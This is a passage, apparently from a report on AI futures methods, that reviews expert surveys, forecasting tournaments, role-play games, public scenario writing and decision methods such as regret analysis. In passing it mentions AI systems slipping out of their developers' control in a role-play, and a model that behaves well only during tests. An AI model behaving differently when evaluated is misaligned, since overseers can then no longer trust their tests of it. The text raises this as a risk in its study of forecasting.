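An ordinary survey asks each person once, which makes it easier to reach a large group. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees at three conferences in the summer of 2018, the large general conferences ICML and IJCAI and a smaller one on human-level AI, HLAI. They approached attendees at random, collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses.

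They defined transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, but kept that term and "AGI" out of the questionnaire. Instead they asked about "human tasks", meaning every distinct task that people are currently paid to do. Three of their five scenarios involve many specialised systems that together can do 50%, 90% or 99% of those tasks at least as well as a typical person. The other two involve a single broadly capable system that can do 90% or 99%. For each, respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were:

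| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems, 50% of tasks | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| Specialised systems, 90% of tasks | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| One broad system, 90% of tasks | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| Specialised systems, 99% of tasks | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| One broad system, 99% of tasks | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

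Splitting the question this way was better than asking for a single date. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of all paid tasks by 2028, and a 50% chance that it could do nearly all of them by 2068. Asking only about the last stage would have missed the first, even though a society that had automated half its paid tasks would already look very different.

The medians also don't show the extreme answers. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer that the researchers interpreted as "never", and a few very large answers distort the means so much that they become inconsistent. The mean wait for a 50% chance of AI being able to do 90% of tasks is 65 years with specialised systems and 61 years with a single broad system. The wait for specialised systems should be no longer, because a single system able to do 90% of tasks would satisfy both descriptions.

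Respondents disagreed even about what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do in 2018. The median answer was 21.5%, but answers covered the whole possible range. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such answers have minimal value for quantitative forecasting. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that people are paid to do, so each respondent had to imagine one, and some of the disagreement about 2068 may come from respondents imagining different lists.

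In another question, the researchers showed respondents a graph in which the computing used to train leading systems doubled every three and a half months, and asked how likely the trend was to continue. The combined forecast put the chance of it lasting ten more years above 75%. Ten years contain about 34 such doublings, which multiply the computing by roughly 20 billion. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper in that time, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $20 trillion at the end, close to the annual output of the United States in 2018. Probably few respondents did this calculation. People who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how much the world can spend on chips, and a survey gives them little reason to check.

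After allowing for job, region and gender, HLAI attendees expected a single system able to do 99% of tasks to arrive in less than half the time that the others did. They were also more certain. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to go to a conference about it, but they may also have thought about it more, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Conference, job, region and gender together explained less than 8% of the variation in forecasts of when such a system would arrive, so most of the disagreement was among people who were similar in these respects.

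Outsiders sometimes expect faster progress than experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which two groups of experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, while readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI gave 2039.

### Tasks or jobs?

Wording can matter more than the choice of experts. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors of papers at major AI conferences, asks some respondents when machines will be able to outperform people at every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when machines will be able to do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. The median dates for a 50% chance were these:

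| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | in 45 years | in 120 years | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could do every job. The date for full automation should therefore be no later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two questions in the 2016 survey as logically equivalent. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey told respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption, so deployment should not have affected their answers.

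More likely, the two questions bring different things to mind. Someone who hears "every task" may think of writing code, reading scans and translating contracts, while "every occupation" brings to mind a nurse, a judge or a plumber, including the parts of their jobs that are hard to picture a machine doing. Neither answer is better evidence of what the respondent really believes, and quite possibly many respondents had no settled belief until they read the question.

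Even when the definition stays the same, estimates depend on how the question is asked. In the 2016 survey, half the respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and the other half estimated the probability for a given year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. Estimates moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a shift of about the same size that received far more attention.

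A planner can learn more from the change between the two surveys than from the dates themselves. AI Impacts used the same wording both times, so any bias from the wording should have affected both surveys. Both dates also moved in the same direction, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 2023 survey drew on more conferences.

Scenario writers risk building a story of mass unemployment around the 2047 date from one survey, although the same researchers, when asked about jobs, put that outcome in the next century.

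### Coming back to the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to question the same group regularly over three years. Most surveys end before anyone can check the respondents' predictions. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Skilled forecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Some questions concern events only months away, so the institute can score those answers and check whether the more accurate respondents make different forecasts for 2040 than the others do.

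In an early round, the panel also assigned probabilities to three short descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but falls short of transforming much. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between the two. On average, experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

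These percentages are forecasts of the panel's future judgment. The question asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. An expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects everyone to agree once it happens, would answer 23%. So would an expert who is certain of moderate progress but expects 23% of colleagues to mistake it for rapid progress. The institute had a good reason to ask this way, because "rapid progress" has no official measurement and somebody has to decide which description came true. But a scenario writer who reports the figure as the probability of rapid progress misstates what the experts were asked.

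Members of the longitudinal panel judged whole scenarios, so they could consider which developments tend to occur together. This also avoided the averaging of separate ratings that weakened the study by Kilian and colleagues. But the panel had to fit every possible future into one of three scenarios, and a world in which AI transforms mathematics and leaves hospitals untouched fits none of them well.

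### Why put people in a room?

Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that surveys reveal what people think but not why. They also treat each person separately, although an AI race depends on how people react to each other. A minister might sincerely say in a survey that she would never cut corners on safety, then do so when a rival announces a better model.

Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reviewed ways of exploring AI futures, from films and novels to workshops and data trends, and found flaws in all of them. Novelists have to entertain, and film-makers like an AI with a body, which draws attention away from AI that exists only as software. Specialists tend to see the future through their own discipline. Expert groups can fall into groupthink, and government inquiries tend to avoid the most disputed questions, which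 may be the ones that need attention.

Video games let players make only the choices that the designers thought of. Avin knew this from experience, having helped write an add-on for the strategy game *Civilization V* in which players can win by building a superintelligence and may destroy the world in the attempt. Someone in a role-play session can propose a joint laboratory to a rival, while a video game player can do so only if the software includes that option.

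When Avin wrote the review, he knew of no participatory exercises on the long-term future of AI, and he called for realistic role-plays that would draw on expert knowledge. The result was Intelligence Rising, which Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), after two years of development and more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. They intended it to train people who work on AI and its regulation, and to explore how the future might go.

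In a session of Intelligence Rising, small teams play governments and leading AI companies. Each turn covers several years. The teams confer, bargain with one another, and decide which research to fund and what other actions to take, sometimes in secret. Facilitators work out the consequences, announce new technologies and crises, and start the next turn from the changed world. Some technologies require earlier ones, so a team that wants the most powerful systems has to choose what to develop along the way and what to neglect.

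### What 43 games can establish

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, later drew lessons from 43 games. Races between the teams were destabilising, and the interests of companies and their governments often clashed. Teams made international agreements but had difficulty keeping them intact. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, since a lead gives little advantage if a rival can steal the model. AI 2027, which drew on separate role-plays, includes a very similar theft.

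These lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, and the facilitators also decide what happens in them. Suppose the rules gave every racing team a 20% chance of losing control of its system on each turn. If two teams raced for five turns, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Nearly every race would end badly, and observers would conclude that racing is dangerous. But they would only have rediscovered the 20%. (The figure is invented, and a facilitator's sense of what is realistic can have the same effect without any figure at all.)

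Players' choices are more informative, because the rules do not determine them. If teams keep racing after they have seen how risky it is, the reasons they give deserve attention. One team may believe that the other will race anyway. Another may misread a defensive step as preparation for an attack, as governments have done before. Scenario writers can use the transcript to find a believable route into an arms race.

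Role-play is weak evidence of what real governments would do. Players have no voters, no careers at stake and no intelligence agencies, and they make decisions in minutes that a cabinet would debate for months. They may also take risks to see what happens because they know it is a game. Many will have read the same books about AI races, so they can end up acting out an argument they brought with them. Avin adds that gaps in the group's knowledge can slow or derail the conversation, so a session depends heavily on who is present and who runs it.

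Organisers could test some of these worries by running the same game separately with former officials, engineers and students and comparing the outcomes. They could also change only one rule between sessions. If agreements collapse in most sessions where the teams cannot inspect each other's laboratories but hold in most sessions where they can, that would be some evidence about the effect of inspection, even if neither version is realistic. With 43 games whose players, facilitators and rules all varied, it is much harder to tell which differences mattered.

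### RAND and the day after AGI

RAND has used "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first for nuclear proliferation and later for attacks on computer networks. Participants advise on how to respond to a crisis set in the near future. Then they return to the present and consider what the government should do now in light of that crisis.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as senior US national security officials. Their advice varied with the definition of AGI they used and the lead time they had. If AGI means a system that outperforms half of skilled adults at mental work, officials would have reason to worry about jobs and about criminals with capable assistants. If it means a system that outperforms nearly all experts, including weapons designers, the military questions come first. With five years, advisers can recommend training inspectors or building secure data centres,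 but with five weeks they can recommend little beyond orders to the people and institutions already in place.

Because recommendations vary with the definition of AGI and the amount of warning, citing an exercise as showing that "officials who faced AGI recommended closer control of the laboratories" means little without those two details. Planners can use the variation to sort measures. Those that participants recommend under every definition and lead time are candidates for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well in every scenario. The others can wait for evidence about which situation is developing.

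### Stories from people outside the field

Few of the people in these panels and games would lose their jobs to a chatbot or have to rely on one for medical advice. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger have tried to involve people who might. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), they asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write scenarios about how generative AI, which produces text, pictures or sound, could harm the news and what might reduce that harm. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), they asked 106 American citizens to write a short story about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots and to explain why those effects mattered to them.

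The researchers then sorted the stories by theme and compared groups of writers. The news scenarios included false reports that readers could not recognise as false and journalists who lost their jobs. In the chatbot study, the effects people foresaw varied with their backgrounds and their attitudes to AI. Researchers can learn more from a story about a chatbot repeating a private conversation to an employer than from a tick beside "loss of privacy", because the story includes a cause, a victim and a point at which somebody could have prevented the harm.

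The number of stories about a harm shows how readily people think of it, not how likely it is. If a third of the writers describe lonely people who prefer a chatbot to their friends, that may be because newspapers have been writing about the idea. A harm that nobody mentions could still be the most serious, and members of the public would struggle to notice some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only during tests.

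The public can also judge scenarios written by others. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had a language model write stories about harms from AI, then rewrite them as if a transparency rule in the EU's AI Act were in force. People who rated both versions thought the rule would help with harms to work and well-being but would do little for social cohesion or security. Using a model let the researchers produce many matched pairs of stories more quickly than human writers could. But a rater who reads that a warning label calmed everybody down is partly rating the model's portrayal of how people respond to labels. The study measures whether a policy seems effective in a story, although its title, *Simulating Policy Impacts*, could suggest that it measures the policy's actual effects.

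### How much say do participants get?

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) examines how computer scientists use scenarios more generally. It draws on a search of the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025. Of 555 records, 59 were full papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. Forty of these appeared between 2022 and 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59, all but one of them from 2022 or later.

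They found five main purposes:

| Purpose | Papers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the people affected need and value | 22 | Journalists play a game in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons* about tools for detecting faked videos |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technology on their own terms | 12 | Blind and partially sighted people respond to spoken scenarios |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | Computing students use the television series *Black Mirror* to discuss ethics |
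| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | Software developers look for security threats through role-play |
| Explore reactions to a new technology | 5 | People try out a prototype that shares smells as a phone shares photographs |

Hardly any of this resembles the scenario work by Shell or the Centre for Future Generations. The computing papers are mostly about what a particular product might do to its users and what designers should change. Few test a policy, and Barnett and colleagues see room for more that do. Their search left out journals in social science, law and futures studies, so it would have missed much of the work in those fields.

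The review also graded how much influence participants had, using a scale that other researchers had developed for the design of AI systems. At the lowest level, "consult" (21 of the 59 papers), participants rank options or give feedback on scenarios that the researchers wrote. At "include" (13 papers), they can alter the scenarios. At "collaborate" (17 papers), they help create them but have less authority than the researchers. At "own" (5 papers), they run the process at least as equals and decide the outcome. In the remaining three papers, the authors wrote and judged the scenarios by themselves.

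Non-experts helped to write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the papers, but much of this participation consisted of reacting to scenarios that other people had written. In 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level, experts alone wrote the scenarios. Participants also tended to have the least influence when the purpose was to find out what people need and value, which was the most common purpose. For example, a researcher who starts with a scenario about a voice assistant for older people can learn how they would like it to speak, but will probably not learn that they would prefer a visiting nurse.

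In one of the five papers at the top of the scale, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and talked about what they wanted from green energy. Researchers were there mainly to help the discussion along. This takes time and trust, and the researchers had worked with the community for years beforehand. An online survey can collect a thousand stories in a week, but it would be difficult to repeat this exercise with that many people.

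Giving participants more influence does not make a scenario more accurate. A community knows what it wants and what would disrupt its life, but it has no special knowledge of how fast AI research will progress. Scenario builders could use the community's knowledge, for instance in the separate social scenarios that Virmajoki and Laakkonen proposed. Nurses could write scenarios about their hospital that include staff shortages, unwritten rules and machines that nobody trusts. A technical team could then add the assumption that AI does most clerical work by 2030, and the nurses could identify which of the resulting events would never happen on their ward.

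## How can a good scenario be told from a bad one?

Readers can judge a scenario by whether it is plausible, whether it is consistent with itself, whether its events came about, and whether it helped anyone make a better decision. A nurse who points out that an event would never happen on her ward, for example, is testing plausibility. The same scenario can do well on one test and badly on another, and each test suits some types of scenario better than others.

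### Consistent, plausible, accurate, useful

Internal consistency is the minimum requirement for every type of scenario. It is also the easiest to check, because the reader needs no knowledge of the future. For example, a scenario fails if data centres triple their electricity use in two years in a country whose grid has no spare capacity, and nobody builds a power station or cuts other demand. Morphological analysis can catch two end states that contradict each other, but finding this kind of mistake requires adding up the quantities year by year. Passing the test proves little, since an implausible story can also be consistent.

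Plausibility matters most for exploratory scenarios, whose authors claim only that the events could happen. Judgments of plausibility depend heavily on who makes them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes unpublished work in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The specialists disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough. The specialists' first answers had apparently reflected how strange the idea sounded more than what they knew about diseases.

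A scenario team can try something similar on its own drafts. Fazer, the Finnish food company, asked a language model why each of its stories might be implausible, and Ramirez and colleagues report that it also had outside experts review them.

Accuracy in hindsight is the right test for predictive scenarios, including scenario forecasts such as AI 2027, whose authors have graded its first year. For a scenario set, a reader can ask instead whether events stayed within the range that the set covered. If three scenarios put unemployment in 2030 at 4, 6 and 9%, and it turns out to be 14%, the set has failed the people who relied on it, even though its authors never gave a probability. (A team could always pass by making the range enormous, so the range has to be narrow enough to plan with.)

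Usefulness is the main test for strategic and normative scenarios, because their purpose is to help somebody act. Fazer's planners started with questions such as what a double-digit fall in sales volume would mean. They found these questions too self-centred, because the questions covered the company's results but not the outside events that might cause them. They later rejected finished scenarios that were not distinctive enough or had too little to do with the assumptions behind the company's strategy. A normative scenario also needs readers who have the power to take its first steps.

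Asking participants whether a scenario exercise was useful is an unreliable test, because people who enjoyed a workshop tend to call it useful. Comparing the decisions of similar teams that did and did not use scenarios would provide better evidence.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Oxford school holds that the probabilities of scenarios are impossible to judge, and that including them would weaken the scenarios' challenge to the future managers already assume. If a report gives that future a 60% probability and the three alternatives 15%, 15% and 10%, managers have a good excuse to carry on as before.

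Forecasters answer that planners then have no way to decide where to focus their effort. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario planning, concedes that any strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody must judge which scenarios are more likely. Beard and colleagues make a similar point about existential risk. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might help prevent a natural pandemic, but it might also start a pandemic itself. Weighing these possibilities requires some idea of how likely each is.

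Planners who don't assign probabilities to their scenarios still have to judge how much attention each one deserves. A ministry that divides its staff equally between five scenarios has decided that they deserve equal attention, but nobody outside the ministry can examine its reasons.

Sarma and colleagues take an intermediate position in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. They advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, without debating precise odds. They also explain why officials have made so little use of forecasts. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Conditional forecasts, such as 20% without export controls and 12% with them, would be more helpful. Scenario writers could supply the conditions, and forecasters could estimate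 the probabilities.

Part of the dispute is about false precision, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a way to reduce. The IPCC states how likely an outcome is separately from its confidence in that judgement, which it bases on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A scenario team could likewise write "about 10%, low confidence", so that planners have an estimate to use but know not to rely on it too heavily.

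### When every story seems likely

Consultants often sell scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested that claim in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), an almost twenty-year study of political forecasts. He divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, and found that foxes forecast better. If scenario exercises open people's minds, they should make hedgehogs forecast more like foxes.

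Tetlock tried the exercises on two questions, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes that added up to 100%, as they should. Then they judged more specific versions of the future, which combined election victories for Quebec's separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the probabilities of these versions added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

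In an invented example, an expert starts by giving Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then considers four ways it could break up. Each is easy to picture once described, so she gives each 12%, or 48% in all. She also considers three ways it could stay together and gives them 35%, 30% and 25%, or 90% in all, which brings the total to 138%.

Scaling her numbers back to 100% doesn't correct the error. The break-up now gets 48/138, or about 35%, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes. When they adjusted their answers to add up to 100%, they tended not to return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

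*Mind Wide Open*, a blog post on the same chapter, adds that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed the odd scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, LeCompte reports that the effect was larger when scenarios were more detailed and when they described change rather than continuity. Published AI scenarios tend to be detailed and to describe a lot of change. However, LeCompte describes the evidence that accuracy fell as limited, and it covers only two topics.

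Other experiments showed benefits. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that working through scenarios could make people give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He argued that the method uses one bias, the tendency to believe a vivid and coherent story, to counter another, overconfidence. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found in an experiment that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses.

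These results are compatible with Tetlock's. A wider range helps someone whose range was too narrow but can harm someone whose range was about right. Foxes had less overconfidence to correct. Hedgehogs were very overconfident, but Collins concludes that the exercise failed to open their minds. None of the three studies can show how months of scenario work affect a company or a government.

Exercises about the past worked better in Tetlock's study. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. According to LeCompte, reconsidering past conditions partly corrected the experts' memories of their forecasts. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

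A few simple rules might prevent much of the harm. The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting study led by Tetlock, gave some participants scenario training and others probability training. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100%. Each kind of training took less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls this training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their results.

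A scenario team that wants probabilities could also assign them to the broad outcomes before anyone writes a story, and then divide each outcome's probability among the stories that lead to it. In the Canadian example, the probabilities of the four routes to a break-up would have to add up to 20%, however vivid the routes were.

### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Predicted dates for human-level AI have a poor reputation, largely because of a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They analysed 95 predictions from the preceding decades and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this second finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper is still a reason to be suspicious of predictions that keep placing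 human-level AI about twenty years away, but it no longer supports the view that experts have no special knowledge of the question.

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check because they come due sooner. In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests, made on a forecasting platform called Hypermind. The first results came a year later:

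| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The mathematics result was far outside what the forecasters had thought possible. Progress on altered images, the only reliability test among the four, was slower than they expected. A scenario writer who had used a single speed for "AI progress" would have underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it on altered images.

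Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, repeated the comparison for MATH and MMLU and included his own forecasts. By June 2023 the best MATH score had reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. He ranked himself and the public forecasting site Metaculus about equal, followed by AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and Hypermind. He based this ranking on only two tests. The experts and superforecasters had made forecasts for 2024 and 2030, so he judged them partly by how well they agreed with newer Metaculus forecasts.

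Definitions mattered too. Soon after the deadline, a system scored 84.3% on MATH by running code, which the rules did not allow. A scenario in which AI "solves most competition problems" should therefore specify which tools the AI can use.

Another forecasting project began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Convergence Analysis quotes an analysis of the same tournament which found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance and were worse than usual for the site. Mühlbacher and Scoblic reviewed Metaculus more favorably but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

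### The experts who would not agree

The experts and superforecasters in Steinhardt's ranking came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made individual forecasts. Experts and superforecasters then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, and later in mixed groups, before forecasting individually again. They earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading others, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

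*The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts and superforecasters were supposed to converge on good predictions but did not. The experts gave much higher estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, and most of the gap remained after months of debate. The tournament's own report, which Convergence Analysis quotes, calls this failure to converge its most puzzling scientific question.

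By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

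The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines worldwide captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. A general bias against change therefore cannot explain the errors on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

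Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, which favours such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

These results don't show whom to believe about the distant future, though that would be their most valuable use. Participants who did well on the short-range questions had no consistent view of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Similarly, in a survey that asked 421 forecasters to predict 2025 before it began, those who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

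That survey also shows how much forecasting accuracy can vary with the year and the group. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for two of five tests of AI ability, too high for one and too low for the other two. On cybersecurity tasks, the forecasters expected a score of 62%, but the best system reached 82%. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most of the forecasters were junior and already expected rapid progress, so their better results on several tests do not show that forecasters in general had improved.

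Forecasts about subjects that change slowly have a longer track record. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that Tetlock's project collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which nobody could fully check until 2022. The questions concern national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. The researchers chose these subjects because they rarely change and have known causes, which gives forecasters a fair chance, but neither is true of transformative AI. Beard and colleagues also note that superforecasters' success declines noticeably for events more than a year away, and many AI scenarios cover five or ten years.

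### Ten ways to estimate a catastrophe

Forecasters who want a probability for an event that has never happened need some method for producing one. Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods behind more than 60 published estimates, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and rated ten methods on a four-point scale from very low to high. They used four criteria:

- **Rigour:** whether the method makes good use of the limited evidence and can take in new information.
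- **Uncertainty:** whether it shows how unsure the estimate is and helps to correct bias.
- **Accessibility:** whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
- **Utility:** whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
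| Simple models and past frequencies | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also allow causes to affect each other | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
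| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured methods such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method was best overall, and each scored low or very low on at least one criterion. The most rigorous methods are also the hardest for a small team to use. The ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements, some less certain than others, but the table is still a helpful warning against choosing a method because it is easy to use.

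A clear method can still produce an unreliable number. Two analyses of the risk of influenza research starting a pandemic used the same simple model, in which a pandemic requires a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Every source on AI in the review depended on subjective opinion. Most used simple surveys, which have a mathematical trap for anyone who builds a scenario from them. Suppose three experts give these answers about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

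| Expert | Chance that it arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median expert puts the combined chance at 9%, but multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. A writer should use each expert's own combined answer instead.

Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods for AI in particular. When they wrote, they knew of no attempt by superforecasters to estimate the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters made such estimates in the 2022 tournament, but the participants failed to agree, which suggests that structured methods alone cannot settle the question.

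Scenarios can also help produce an estimate. In one method the review describes, an assessor imagines a way humanity could die out and considers how typical it is of all possible futures, then repeats this until most of the possibilities seem covered. Finally, the assessor estimates what share of futures end in extinction. Tetlock's results suggest a danger here, because someone who spends a week imagining extinctions may come to find them more likely.

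Seth Baum replied to the review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which expands on why these probabilities are so hard to estimate. A forum post about the exchange, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, summarises the answer from the reviewers, Beard and colleagues. They accept Baum's point that rigour and accessibility conflict, but argue that researchers could easily improve on both. For example, stating assumptions and uncertainty takes almost no effort. The reviewers think researchers often leave these out to protect their reputations, because a confident number sounds more credible and hidden reasoning is harder to attack.

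### Testing the plan instead of the story

Planners can avoid some of these problems by testing their decisions against the scenarios. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes robust decision making, a method for finding plans that do acceptably well across many futures. One common measure is regret, the difference between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best available plan would have achieved.

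Here is an invented example. A government can wait and see how AI develops, prepare in stages, or start an emergency programme straight away. Each cell gives the policy's value to the country on a scale from 0 to 100, with its regret in brackets:

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 72 (0) | 10 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 75 (15) | 70 (2) | 45 (35) | 35 |
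| Emergency programme | 40 (50) | 55 (17) | 80 (0) | 50 |

If progress is rapid, the best policy is the emergency programme, with a value of 80. Waiting is worth 10, so its regret is 80 − 10 = 70. Preparing in stages is not the best policy in any of the three scenarios, but its largest regret is 35, lower than that of any other policy. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would therefore prepare in stages, and it would not need to assign a probability to any scenario.

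Robust decision making uses a computer to do this with far more futures than a committee could discuss. Analysts test each policy against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails. They then change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. In the example, they might add a rule that turns staged preparation into an emergency programme once AI passes an agreed level of ability.

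The answer depends on which scenarios the planners included. If they leave out rapid progress as too far-fetched, waiting has no regret and becomes the best choice. If they add a fourth scenario with even faster progress, in which waiting is worth 0, staged preparation 20 and the emergency programme 75, the worst regrets become 75, 55 and 50, and the emergency programme wins. Any of the three policies can therefore win without changing the original numbers. Someone who wants a particular policy could choose scenarios that favour it, and even an honest team has to decide how extreme a future must be before leaving it out.

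Rough probabilities can help with that decision. Suppose the government chooses the policy with the best average result and considers slow progress and steady progress equally likely. Waiting is the best of the three policies if rapid progress has less than about a 20% chance. Staged preparation is best between 20% and 42%, and the emergency programme is best above that. Two advisers who put the chance at 25% and 40% would therefore both recommend staged preparation.

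## Which institutions supported the work, and on what terms?

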